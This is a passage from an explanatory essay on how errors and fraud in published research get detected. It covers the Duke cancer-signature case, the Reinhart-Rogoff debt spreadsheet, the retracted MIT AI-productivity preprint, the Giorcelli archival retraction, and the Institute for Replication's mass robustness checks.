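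The most useful evidence for checking whether an image was generated would be the original files, meaning the full uncropped blot or the microscope's record with its date and settings. A university or government investigator can demand these files, but a sleuth can only ask for them. David told Grove about journals that wait months for an author to respond, only for the author to report having lost the laptop.

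## The Duke cancer signatures: when an error turns out to be misconduct

The Dana-Farber settlement did not identify who had altered the images. In an earlier case at Duke University, federal officials named someone, but only nine years after two outside statisticians began reporting that the results were wrong. For most of that time, the statisticians alleged errors, not dishonesty.

### Predicting which drug will work

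A chemotherapy drug helps some patients and not others, and doctors often can't tell in advance who will benefit. In *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (2006), Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues claimed that gene activity in a tumor could show this. They used the NCI60, a standard panel of 60 lines of human cancer cells that researchers grow in laboratories. Public databases record how each line responds to each drug, and how active thousands of its genes are. For each drug, the Duke team

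1. picked the cell lines most sensitive to the drug and those most resistant to it;
2. found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, which they called the drug's signature;
3. built a model that took the gene activity of a patient's tumor and predicted whether the drug would work.

The Duke team reported success with seven common drugs. Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to help. The article did not describe the analysis well enough to repeat, so the two worked backward from the published results to figure out what the Duke team must have done. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter that covered the case for years, reported that this took them about 1,500 hours.

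### Genes from the wrong row

In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) checked the cisplatin signature that the Duke team had published in 2007. They plotted the activity of the listed genes across 30 cell lines, and the sensitive and resistant lines looked much the same. When they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data file, the lines separated clearly, and the Duke team's software reproduced the published picture exactly.

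A hypothetical file with four genes shows how this can happen. The software compares sensitive and resistant cells and picks out data rows 2 and 4, the genes whose activity differs most. Someone then looks up their names in a spreadsheet but forgets that its first line is a header.

| Data row | Spreadsheet line | Gene | Activity in sensitive cells | Activity in resistant cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
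| 1 | 2 | A | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3 | B | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4 | C | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 5 | D | 2.4 | 8.0 |

The signature is B and D, but lines 2 and 4 of the spreadsheet contain A and C, which behave the same in both groups. The published list doesn't look wrong, because it has the right length and contains real genes, and a reader who looks them up may well find a paper linking one of them to cancer. The picture beside the list still shows a clean split, because the software drew it from the correct rows. The real lists were even harder to check by eye because they used manufacturer's codes. Slides from Baggerly's talk *Rigor and Reproducibility* (2026) show one list with 1881_at where the reanalysis gave 1882_g_at.

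A shift like this misnames the genes but need not affect the model's predictions. The Duke team made roughly this argument, calling most of its mistakes clerical. But after Baggerly and Coombes corrected the shift, only 41 of the 45 cisplatin genes matched the software's output. The software had not picked the other four, which were the DNA repair genes that the Duke team had cited as a sign that the signature made biological sense. Two of them were not on the chip used to measure the cells.

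### Sensitive and resistant, reversed

Swapped labels are more dangerous than shifted names, because a model trained on swapped labels recommends a drug for the patients least likely to benefit from it. In the Duke team's file for doxorubicin, also called adriamycin, the "sensitive" group included a cell line named NCI/ADR-RES, for "adriamycin resistant". The file also labeled 23 of the 122 patient samples for testing the model as sensitive and 99 as resistant, while the data cited in the 2006 article had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant.

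Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team published a correction and posted a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of those were duplicates, and six samples were still labeled both sensitive and resistant.

Baggerly and Coombes also tried the method without the mistakes, and its predictions were no better than chance. The method should have failed for one drug, cyclophosphamide, because the body has to convert it into its active form, so it has no direct effect on cells in a dish. A 2007 paper had nonetheless reported predictions for the drug that scored 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction scored 0.348.

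### Letters, trials and a false scholarship

They had first written to Nevins in November 2006. The Duke team answered questions and sent data, and by January 2007 it had acknowledged the shifted rows. In May it insisted that the method worked and ended the discussion.

The journals gave the critics little help. *Nature Medicine* printed a critical letter in November 2007, alongside a reply from Potti and Nevins that rejected its conclusions. A presentation by Baggerly (2011), *Forensic Bioinformatics*, lists the rejections that followed. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* twice rejected a letter about the cisplatin paper without giving a reason. *Lancet Oncology* rejected another because it considered the issue "a statistical debate with no right or wrong answer". *Nature Medicine* refused a second letter and referred the critics back to Nevins and Potti.

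In June 2009 Baggerly and Coombes learned that Duke was already using the signatures to choose patients' treatment. They sent a full article to the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, which accepted it within two weeks. By then Duke had three trials under way, two in lung cancer and one in breast cancer. Most accounts say the trials enrolled 117 patients, but the figures in the US Institute of Medicine's report *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) add up to 127.

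The National Cancer Institute (NCI), which had found discrepancies while reviewing a different proposed trial, contacted Duke that September. Duke suspended the trials in October and asked two outside statisticians to review the method. During the review, Baggerly found errors in all 59 samples in a newly posted set of test data. The sample labels were wrong for 43, and the gene labels were wrong for the other 16. He sent his findings to Duke, but Nevins asked the university to keep them from the reviewers. Duke agreed, fearing that the findings might "bias" the reviewers. According to the Institute of Medicine, the reviewers could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the papers. They still called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

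On July 16, 2010, *Prominent Duke Scientist Claimed Prizes He Didn't Win, Including Rhodes Scholarship* (Goldberg, 2010) reported that Potti had falsely claimed a Rhodes Scholarship in several grant applications, one of which had won $729,000 from the American Cancer Society. Potti replied that he had been "a nominee". Three days after the report, 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director about the trials, and within a week Duke had suspended the trials again, this time permanently.

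Public opinion changed mostly because of the scholarship claim on a CV, after three years of statistical criticism had failed to change it. But the NCI was already examining the research. Its statistician Lisa McShane had failed to reproduce the cisplatin test, and on June 29 the institute had asked Duke for the original raw data. The trials might well have ended without the scholarship story, though probably more slowly.

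William Barry, a Duke statistician, then compared the data behind the cisplatin test with the original measurements. The test seemed to work only with the altered data. Another dataset, of 133 breast cancer patients, listed the wrong outcome for 24 of them. There were 12 errors in each direction, so the totals of 34 responders and 99 nonresponders were still correct. Anyone who checked only the summary figures would have missed these errors, as with the 13 changed grades in the deadline study.

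The first retraction came in November 2010, and Potti resigned the same month. Baggerly and Coombes pointed out that they had reported the same problems a year earlier. Patients sued in 2011, and the last lawsuits settled in 2015.

### The finding of 2015

HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) sets out the conclusions of the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US health department. The office found that Potti had

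- reversed the outcomes of the 24 patients;
- switched whether cancer had come back for 46 of 89 samples in a file he gave a colleague;
- changed values in the cisplatin data that went to the NCI in 2010;
- told a grant agency that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when the study had enrolled only four and none had responded.

The third item means the NCI had been checking the cisplatin test against falsified data. The office also listed nine papers containing false data, all since retracted. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings, but he agreed that for five years he would do research funded by the department only under supervision.

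The findings do not mention the shifted rows, which may have been an honest mistake. If so, carelessness helped to expose the fraud. People still described the case differently after the official finding. Potti's new employer, a cancer clinic in North Dakota, told The Cancer Letter that the office had concluded he "made mistakes". Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said in The Duke Chronicle's *New Office of Research Integrity report clear* (2015) that it was now clear "there was fraud involved", and the notice supports his description.

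### What each charge sets in motion

| | Error | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to show | The result is wrong | Someone fabricated, falsified or plagiarized, at least recklessly |
| Who decides | The authors and the journal | A university committee, often with federal oversight |
| Who sees the evidence | Potentially any reader | Mostly the investigators |
| Usual result if upheld | A correction, sometimes a retraction | Retractions and penalties, sometimes lawsuits |
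| At Duke | Corrections in 2007 and 2008 | An investigation from July 2010 to November 2015 |

The legal standard for misconduct is lower than many scientists would expect. Kennedy (2024), in *Addressing researcher fraud*, explains that under US rules the evidence only has to make misconduct more likely than not. But outsiders rarely have the emails, original files and interviews that bear on intent. Baggerly recalled that the Office of Research Integrity asked "can you prove fraud?" and whether he could prove harm to patients, and needed this before it could get involved. He and Coombes could prove that gene lists were wrong, but that did not prove fraud or harm.

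Even investigators with full access may not be able to tell who was responsible. Kennedy describes a researcher who was investigated twice, and neither investigation could identify who had committed the fraud. The first cleared the researcher for lack of evidence, while the second held them responsible because they were the senior author on all the papers.

### Should critics allege only error?

Outsiders can prove error but seldom intent, so one proposal is that they allege only error. Kennedy similarly argues that looking for signs of fraud is acceptable, but that publicly accusing a particular person without direct evidence and a thorough investigation is unethical. This restraint protects innocent people. It also helps critics, who can be completely right about an error without knowing who caused it, and who are less likely to face a lawsuit like Gino's if they don't allege fraud.

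Baggerly and Coombes followed this rule for years, with discouraging results. Duke's leaders told the Institute of Medicine that they had at first seen a disagreement about obscure methods and had not realized the underlying data might be corrupt. Journals could print a correction and consider the matter closed.

Goldberg (2015), in *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab*, published a 2008 memo by Bradford Perez, a medical student working for Potti. Perez had noticed that the group dropped samples that didn't fit and then reported how well a signature worked. He complained that his concerns had been "labeled a 'difference of opinion'", and deans steered him toward settling the matter with Nevins. Duke later said no whistleblower had come forward.

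People who object to the error-only rule also argue that if critics stay silent about fraud, a person's other papers go unexamined. A wrong gene list gives readers little reason to doubt an unrelated study, but a falsified dataset gives them reason to doubt everything its author has handled. Once Duke suspected misconduct, it reviewed 40 of Potti's papers and contacted his 162 co-authors. In August 2011 it expected to retract about two-thirds of the papers in full or in part. According to the Institute of Medicine, none of the co-authors had asked for a retraction before Duke contacted them. The federal findings also covered papers on blood clots and colon cancer, which Baggerly and Coombes had not examined in their 2009 article.

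This is a strong argument for investigating suspected fraud but a weaker one for outsiders declaring it, because the evidence in 2007 fit incompetence just as well. Baggerly and Coombes needed someone to compare the data with the original records, as Barry finally did, and nobody had to guess at motives to do that. So the error-only rule seems right for what critics publish, provided that they also say when a pattern is hard to explain by accident, and that institutions check the raw data when an error is serious enough. Duke should have checked because patients' treatment depended on whether the data were right.

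### Why a retraction sounds like an accusation

The largest early study of the causes of retraction is *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (2012), by Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall. They classified 2,047 biomedical and life science papers listed as retracted in PubMed, and attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error. The misconduct figure includes duplicate publication (14.2%), which the US definition of misconduct excludes. Fraud or suspected fraud (43.4%) and plagiarism (9.8%) together account for just over half of the retractions.

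Retraction notices can omit the real cause. The notice for the Duke cisplatin paper cited an "inability to reproduce the experiments", so anyone relying on the notice alone in 2010 would have attributed the retraction to error. Fang and colleagues also consulted other sources, such as misconduct reports, and concluded that incomplete notices had led earlier studies to underestimate fraud.

These figures don't show that most wrong papers are fraudulent, because journals often correct honest errors without retracting the paper, and many errors are never noticed. The study also predates the mass retractions of paper-mill articles. But if most retractions involve misconduct, an author who asks for a retraction invites suspicion, even when the cause was a shifted row. That gives honest authors a reason to resist criticism they might otherwise accept.

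### Overclaiming in machine learning

People who break machine learning defenses have nearly always alleged that a defense is weaker than its designers said. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, could prove this without raw data, a misconduct committee or any judgment about the designers' honesty.

They also had a fixed model to attack, while Baggerly and Coombes did not, because the Duke team kept changing its data. The first version of the doxorubicin signature used 22 cell lines, and the data posted in February 2007 included 28. The Institute of Medicine considered it a serious flaw that the team had not finalized its models before testing them. If Duke had released a final model, outsiders could have tried it on tumors from patients whose response they already knew, which would have been much closer to breaking a defense.

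Breaking a defense reveals little about whether its designer was honest. A designer who made up an accuracy figure would look the same as one who tested the defense with a weak attack, and attackers would have little reason to check that person's other papers. Break papers quickly show whether a defense works, but the absence of fraud charges in them is not evidence that fraud is rare.

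## Economics: a spreadsheet error in a study of public debt, and later charges of fabrication

In the best-known correction in economics, the authors sent their critic the spreadsheet, whereas Baggerly and Coombes had to guess how the Duke team had done its analysis.

### The 90% threshold

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth with public debt in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of debt to national income. Growth averaged between 2.8% and 4.1% a year in the three groups with debt below 90%, and −0.1% in the group above 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff also noted that median growth was only about one percentage point lower above the threshold, a much smaller drop than in the averages.

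The paper came out while governments were deciding how quickly to cut the deficits left by the financial crisis. George Osborne, soon to become Britain's finance minister, used the 90% threshold in a lecture in February 2010. Paul Ryan, chairman of the US House budget committee, cited the study in a budget plan, and the European commissioner Olli Rehn referred to the threshold in a letter to finance ministers. All three already wanted lower deficits, so it is hard to tell how much the study changed policy.

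Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, picked the paper for a course assignment to reproduce a published result. He could not get the same averages from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website. In April 2013 they sent him their working spreadsheet. Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, posted their critique as a working paper that month, and the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* later published it.

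### Three faults in one average

The famous mistake was a spreadsheet formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded the first years after the Second World War in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, although they had data for those years and all three countries then had debts above 90%. New Zealand's economy grew by more than 7% in three of its four missing years. Without them, New Zealand had only one year in the high-debt group, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%.

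The third fault, in the critics' view, was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged the years within each country, then averaged the countries, so a country with one year above 90% counted as much as a country with nineteen. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. Taking only Britain and New Zealand, the two methods give

- by country: (2.4 − 7.6) / 2 = −2.6%;
- by year: (19 × 2.4 − 7.6) / 20 = 1.9%.

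The full high-debt group was small enough to check by hand, using the figures that Herndon, Ash and Pollin published.

| Country | Years in the published average | Their average growth | All available years | Their average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0 | – | 5 | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 0 | – | 25 | 2.6% |
| Canada | 0 | – | 5 | 3.0% |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 7 | 2.4% |
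| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.6% | 5 | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | 4 | −2.0% |

The seven growth rates in the published average add up to −0.2, so their mean is almost zero. Someone had also typed New Zealand's −7.6 as −7.9, which lowers the mean to the published −0.1%. Fixing the problems one at a time changes the result as follows.

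| Correction, in this order | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Correct the typing slip | 0.0% |
| Restore the five countries | 0.3% |
| Restore the excluded years | 1.9% |
| Count every year equally | 2.2% |

Restoring the excluded years raised the average from 0.3% to 1.9%, but the size of that jump depends on the order in which the faults are corrected. If each year had counted equally from the start, leaving those years out would have lowered the average only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Either of the other two faults alone would also have lowered it to 1.9%. Most of the drop came from combining the exclusions with the weighting, which left New Zealand with a single terrible year and gave that year a seventh of the total weight. The spreadsheet error got most of the attention but lowered the average by only about 0.3 points.

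The averages for the other three groups barely changed, to 4.2%, 3.1% and 3.2%. Growth was still a percentage point lower in the group above 90% than in the group just below it, but it no longer collapsed.

The spreadsheet error was about as easy to check as a broken defense, since anyone with the file could extend the formula by five rows and see the effect. Both weighting methods are reasonable, so the choice between them is more a matter for a robustness check. Nineteen consecutive years in one country share a government, wars and trading partners, so they aren't nineteen separate pieces of evidence. Weighting by country avoids counting them that way, but it lets one unusual year swing the result.

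### What Reinhart and Rogoff replied

Reinhart and Rogoff replied almost at once and admitted the formula error. They denied picking years to suit their argument, saying they had only recently obtained the early postwar data for those countries and had not finished checking it when they wrote the paper. They defended the weighting as a way to stop a few countries with long periods of high debt from dominating the average.

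They also argued that their main message still held, because the critics' own figures showed slower growth at high debt. In a 2012 paper with Vincent Reinhart, they had studied long periods of debt above 90% and found growth about 1.2 percentage points lower, close to the corrected gap. This is a fair defense of the claim that debt and slow growth go together, but not of the claim that growth drops sharply at 90%, which had made their earlier paper so useful to politicians.

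The corrected averages don't show that debt slows growth either, since slow growth also raises debt. When an economy shrinks, tax receipts fall, governments borrow more, and the debt is divided by a smaller national income. In 2013 Arindrajit Dube, an economist at Herndon's university, used the released data to show that a country's debt level was more closely related to its growth in the preceding years than to its growth afterward, as one would expect if slow growth was causing much of the debt.

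Most later studies have found no universal threshold. *Debt and Growth: Is There a Magic Threshold?* (2014), an IMF working paper by Pescatori, Sandri and Simon, found no level of debt above which a country's medium-term growth prospects got dramatically worse. Countries with high but falling debt grew about as fast as others. Philipp Heimberger's *Do higher public debt levels reduce economic growth?* (2023) combined 816 estimates from 47 studies and found that, on average, an extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to GDP was associated with growth 0.14 percentage points lower. After he allowed for journals' preference for striking results, he could not rule out an effect of zero. Economists still disagree about whether high debt does harm, but few would now defend 90% as a threshold.

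### From corrections to retractions

Reinhart and Rogoff corrected their paper, but it was not retracted. Leading economics journals rarely retract papers. In *Performing the Social Sciences*, the political scientist Ben Ansell (2026) cites a May 2025 count by *The Economist* that found only four retractions in the history of the field's top five journals.

One of them was a 2022 paper in the *American Economic Review* by Charles Boissel and Adrien Matray, on how companies changed their investment after France tripled its dividend tax in 2013. They retracted it in 2023, the second retraction in the journal's history, after other researchers found alterations in the code that the paper did not mention. The critics thought these alterations produced the main findings, but one of the authors said they made no major difference and stood by the results, according to Retraction Watch's *Econ study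 retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023).

The small number of retractions could mean that economists rarely publish unreliable work, or that they rarely check each other's work. Two recent cases suggest that they also find it awkward to ask where data came from.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a preprint titled *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that a large US company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials. The preprint did not name the company, and outsiders had no access to the data. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

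A critic could therefore ask only whether the study was plausible. *Academic Culture and Fraud* describes how its writer did so months before MIT acted, after reading the whole paper and its appendices. The writer asked whether a first-year student would have had time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand, in several unfamiliar technical fields, without co-authors or assistants. Other people had private doubts, but some told the writer that even asking was a breach of etiquette, because it hinted at fraud. The writer suggests asking where the data came from in every study that uses a private company's records, so that nobody feels singled out. Banks similarly ask all home buyers where their down payment came from, and few take offense.

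In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them on to MIT, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. On May 16 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) that a confidential review had concluded the paper should be "withdrawn from public discourse". MIT had also written to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper, and to the preprint server. The Decoder reported that MIT acted even though no journal had accepted the paper, because the paper was already influencing debate about AI in science.

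MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", but that statement does not accuse Toner-Rodgers of making the data up. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reports that he appears to have invented the entire study. He did not respond to the newspaper's earlier requests for comment, according to a passage reproduced by the blogger Chris Brunet. MIT said in May that he had not followed its instruction to withdraw the preprint.

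MIT kept the results of the review secret, citing student privacy law. Economists therefore have to take the review's conclusion on trust, as they did the data. According to The Wall Street Journal, MIT's economics professors have since discussed examining the raw data behind graduate students' papers.

### The Giorcelli dispute

Michela Giorcelli, an economist at UCLA, relied on historical archives, which outsiders can in principle visit. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Giorcelli (2019) studied a program that sent Italian managers to learn from American companies in the 1950s and gave other firms modern machines. She reported that firms that sent managers did better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from machines leveled off.

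Her method depended on an unexpected budget cut that, she wrote, had confined the program to five provinces: Vicenza, Pisa, Monza, Salerno and Palermo. If two similar factories applied, and the cut excluded the one in Bologna but not the one in Vicenza, the trip to America would be a likely explanation for the Vicenza factory's faster growth. But if there was no such limit, the Bologna factory must have missed out for some other reason, perhaps because it was badly run, which would also explain its slower growth.

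Davide Cantoni, an economic historian in Munich, heard Giorcelli present a different study there in 2023 and thought the results looked perfect, though he did not suspect fabrication. He told Il Post that he then read the 2019 paper and began checking it. Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026) describes visits to the three archives where Giorcelli said she had found company accounts and loan applications. Cantoni's comment on the paper (2026), which the *American Economic Review* published under the same title as the original, reports that the program was much smaller than she had said. He counted 360 participants, compared with her 1,275, and could not locate the records on the firms and people who took part. He also found no sign that the program was geographically limited, and Il Post points out that Monza did not become a province until 2004.

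Archives lose and reorganize files, so missing records alone would not prove much. The journal began investigating in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch, and Giorcelli answered its questions with images of documents. Cantoni, who had no direct contact with her about the criticism, received copies from the journal and noticed that the lettering looked wrong for the 1950s. Typical typewriters of the time gave every letter the same width and printed straight quotation marks, but some of the images had letters of varying width and curly quotation marks.

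The journal's publisher then hired an independent font specialist. According to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026), the specialist identified at least some text as modern in nine of the ten images and thought someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The journal's editor also looked for the originals of two documents, and neither matched the image Giorcelli had supplied. This second check matters because someone could have innocently retyped a faded page in modern type, but the original should then contain the same words.

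The journal retracted the paper on December 1, 2026. Its notice raises "serious concerns" about the authenticity of the images and adds that "Dr. Giorcelli contests this retraction," according to *Recent economics fraud scandal raises the general question*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The post calls the case apparent fraud, but the parts of the notice it quotes do not say who altered the images. Giorcelli did not immediately respond to Daily Bruin, and Il Post reported on December 7 that she had not yet answered the accusations publicly.

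Rerunning her code could not have exposed any of this, so Cantoni had to redo the historical research. The retraction came about three years after the seminar.

The journal has informed UCLA, which would have to make any finding of misconduct. The university declined to comment on the retraction, saying it needed to protect its evaluation. UCLA normally investigates only work from the previous six years, and the paper is older than that. But the rule has an exception for researchers who have cited the disputed work more recently, as at Harvard in Gino's case.

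## Economics: one-day events that check published papers

Herndon and Cantoni each checked a single paper, which few economists do. Brodeur, Dreber and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication games* that less than 1% of the papers in the top 50 economics journals between 2010 and 2020 were replications of any kind. They run the Institute for Replication, a nonprofit that tries to check recent papers in bulk. Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, founded it in late 2021.

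The institute is best known for its replication games, one-day events where small teams of volunteers go through the data and code behind published papers. In *More than just copying*, an interview with ZBW, a German economics library, Brodeur recalls improvising the first one, in October 2022, to fill a free Thursday between two seminars in Oslo. He expected five or six people, but 60 or 70 signed up within about three days. By late 2026 the institute had run 85 games in more than 25 countries, according to its *Games & Events*.

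Most teams at the "replication games" run robustness checks instead of replications, because few studies can be repeated with new data in a day. The teams also don't compete with each other. Brodeur says the events are called "replication games" because the name sounded better.

### From shortlist to report

A typical game goes like this:

1. The institute looks for recent papers with usable data and code, in journals that require authors to post them.
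2. About a month before the event, it sorts participants into teams of three to five by subfield and preferred software.
3. About three weeks before, each team gets a shortlist of around five papers in its subfield and picks one. The members read it, download the replication package and divide up the work.
4. On the day, they rerun the authors' code, look for mistakes in it and try other reasonable analyses. At the end, each team spends a few minutes telling the others what it did.
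5. In the following weeks or months, the team finishes its analysis and writes it up using a standard template.
6. Brodeur or another board member checks the report's tone and structure, then sends it to the original authors, who can suggest changes and write a reply. The team can revise its report in response.
7. The institute publishes the report and the reply together. If the authors don't answer even after a reminder, it publishes the report after six months.

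In a hypothetical example from Brodeur, Dreber and colleagues, a paper compares Texas with neighboring states, using survey data from 2018 to 2022, to measure the effect of a policy that Texas introduced in 2020. A team might add more states, extend the period to 2015–2023, or check whether a different survey produces the same result.

The team needs to know the subfield to judge which of these changes are sensible. Brodeur told ZBW that he would not understand a time-series paper, and that a time-series specialist might not understand the methods he uses. In *A New Hope*, he and three other organizers warn that checking papers at this scale could easily become superficial "box-checking".

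Although the games last one day, teams worked on their papers for 13 days on average, according to a supplement to the institute's main study (Brodeur, 2026). About 8% of teams worked for more than 100 days, usually because they had found serious problems and had to go back and forth with the original authors.

### The first 110 papers

That study, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April. It covers 79 economics papers and 31 political science papers published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. Teams at the games checked 83 of the papers, and researchers recruited through the institute's board checked the other 27. The results differ little from those in an earlier working paper, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024).

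| | Working paper, 2024 | Published study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analyses | 5,511 | 6,583 |
| Results that reproduced from the original data and code | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Papers with coding errors | About 25% | About 25% (26 papers) |
| Significant results that stayed significant in the same direction | About 70% | 72% |
| Size of effects in the re-analyses | Smaller than the original in 52% | Median 99% of the original, mean 9% larger |

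The two versions' results on effect size are compatible, although they seem to conflict. If slightly more than half of the re-analyses give a smaller effect, the median will be slightly below the original.

The criteria behind the reproduction rate were lenient in some ways. Teams corrected wrong file paths and installed missing software packages themselves, and did not count these problems as failures. A paper could also pass if its authors had supplied the cleaned data but not the raw data.

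Faulty code can still reproduce a paper's numbers exactly. The worst coding errors included many duplicated observations and, in some papers, incorrect labels for who had received the treatment. Errors were more common in economics (26% of papers) than in political science (16%), perhaps because economists' programs tend to be longer. Many errors did not change a paper's conclusions.

A team ran one paper's code in a newer version of R, a statistical programming language, and about half of the paper's main claims no longer held. The cause was a change in how R generates random numbers by default, not a coding mistake. The paper's results were fragile because they depended on which random numbers the computer drew.

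### How a result can fail without shrinking

The median effect hardly changed in the robustness checks, yet 28% of significant results failed them. This can happen because significance depends on the t statistic, here the effect divided by its standard error (the uncertainty of the estimate), and economists usually want it above 1.96.

Suppose the Texas paper found that the policy raised employment by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1. A team adds more states and gets 1.98 points, with a standard error of 1.1:

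- original analysis: t = 2 / 1 = 2.0, which is significant;
- re-analysis: t = 1.98 / 1.1 = 1.8, which is not.

The result has failed even though the effect is 99% of its original size. Across the study, the average t statistic fell from 1.80 to 1.54.

The original papers also had suspiciously many t statistics just above 1.96, and this cluster disappeared in the re-analyses. Brodeur and colleagues take the cluster as strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results and of authors to submit them. Authors can also be tempted to try many analyses and report the ones that give significant results. Brodeur faced this temptation as a master's student, when he ran 1,000 regressions to find an effect of smoking bans and about 950 showed nothing, he says in *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust* (Klemin, 2025). He eventually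 submitted a thesis reporting no significant effect.

How often results survived depended on what the teams changed:

| Change | Significant results that survived |
|---|---|
| How the outcome is measured | 45% |
| Which observations are included | 64% |
| Which other factors the analysis controls for | 78% |
| Some new data added | 87% |

The 45% comes from only 96 results, so it is less certain than the others. The 87% isn't comparable to SCORE's replication rate of 49%, because only 15 of the 110 reports included any check with new data, and those teams mostly added something like a later round of the same survey.

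Only three papers lost all their significant results, but only 3.6% of papers lost none. A typical paper lost some results but kept most, so calling it simply "robust" or "not robust" would be misleading.

### Experienced critics found more problems

The institute also asked six groups of analysts whether a team's experience affected what it found. Most concluded that teams with more coding experience found the published results less robust. With each group weighted equally, 86% of the estimates pointed in this direction, though only half of those were statistically significant. One of the six groups consisted of Brodeur and Derek Mikola, who led the project, so not all of the groups were outsiders.

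Brodeur and colleagues think experienced critics are better at spotting weak results. Experienced critics may also have deliberately chosen weaker papers, but they were less likely than other teams to say they had picked a paper because they doubted it. It is harder to rule out that they are better at finding some analysis that makes a result disappear.

If the detective explanation is right, the 72% is probably too high. About half of the critics were graduate students, and on average they were three years past their PhD, compared with 11 years for the original authors. Brodeur and colleagues say that if equally qualified teams had checked every paper, they would probably have found the results less robust.

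### What the sample leaves out

The 110 papers came from journals that require data and code, and nine of the 12 journals have someone run the code before publication. The 85% therefore partly measures how well those journals' requirements and checks work, and it can't be applied to economics as a whole.

Brodeur looked at 75 papers based on public data in the *Journal of Development Economics*, which officially required authors to share their data. Forty-seven had no replication package, or only a promise to supply one on request. When he wrote to the authors, seven provided a package.

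The institute has since worked with *Psychological Science*, the journal that retracted the deadline study. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 of the journal's articles from 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% from the authors' final data but only 28% from the raw data, because it was often unclear how the authors had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude.

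Letting teams choose their own papers may also have affected the results. Only 3.6% of teams said they chose a paper because they doubted it, so there is little sign that they sought out papers likely to fail. But about a quarter considered how long the work would take. If they favored papers with clear, well-organized code, the sample probably looks better than the literature it came from.

Because the teams chose their own checks, they could have made the results look worse by running many analyses and reporting only the ones that failed. The institute tells teams that their goal is not to show that a paper is wrong, and asks them to plan their analyses in advance. But nearly every team that wrote a plan departed from it, often because they couldn't tell which checks were possible until they had examined the data. Brodeur advises against treating any of the re-analyses as preregistered.

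Most teams collected no new data, and fewer than half of the replication packages included both complete raw data and the code used to clean them. A team could quickly find a mistake like the formula error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, but it could easily miss errors in data preparation, and a carefully invented dataset could pass every check.

Even a thorough robustness check may not settle an argument. In 2012 the economist David Albouy challenged a famous 2001 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson on how colonial institutions affected later prosperity. In *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues asked 352 experts whether the original results still held. The experts disagreed, but leaned slightly toward Albouy. Economists have no agreed standard for which alternative analyses are fair, comparable to the agreed limit on attacks against image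 classifiers.

### Does routine make checking less personal?

When a rival emails authors about mistakes in their paper, they may wonder about the rival's motives. An email from the institute is less likely to feel like an accusation, because the institute contacts the authors whenever it checks a paper. Its teams use the same template whether or not a paper holds up, and an organizer passes messages between the teams and the authors. Critics can stay anonymous, as about 11% did. When the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank hosted games about their own staff's research, the institute assigned papers at random and did not let anyone check the work of a friend or direct supervisor.

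The institute also prefers not to contact authors until a report is finished, so that they don't worry for months about what it will contain. But in about 40% of cases, the team or the institute asked the authors for clarification during the work, often because they couldn't get the data or make the code run.

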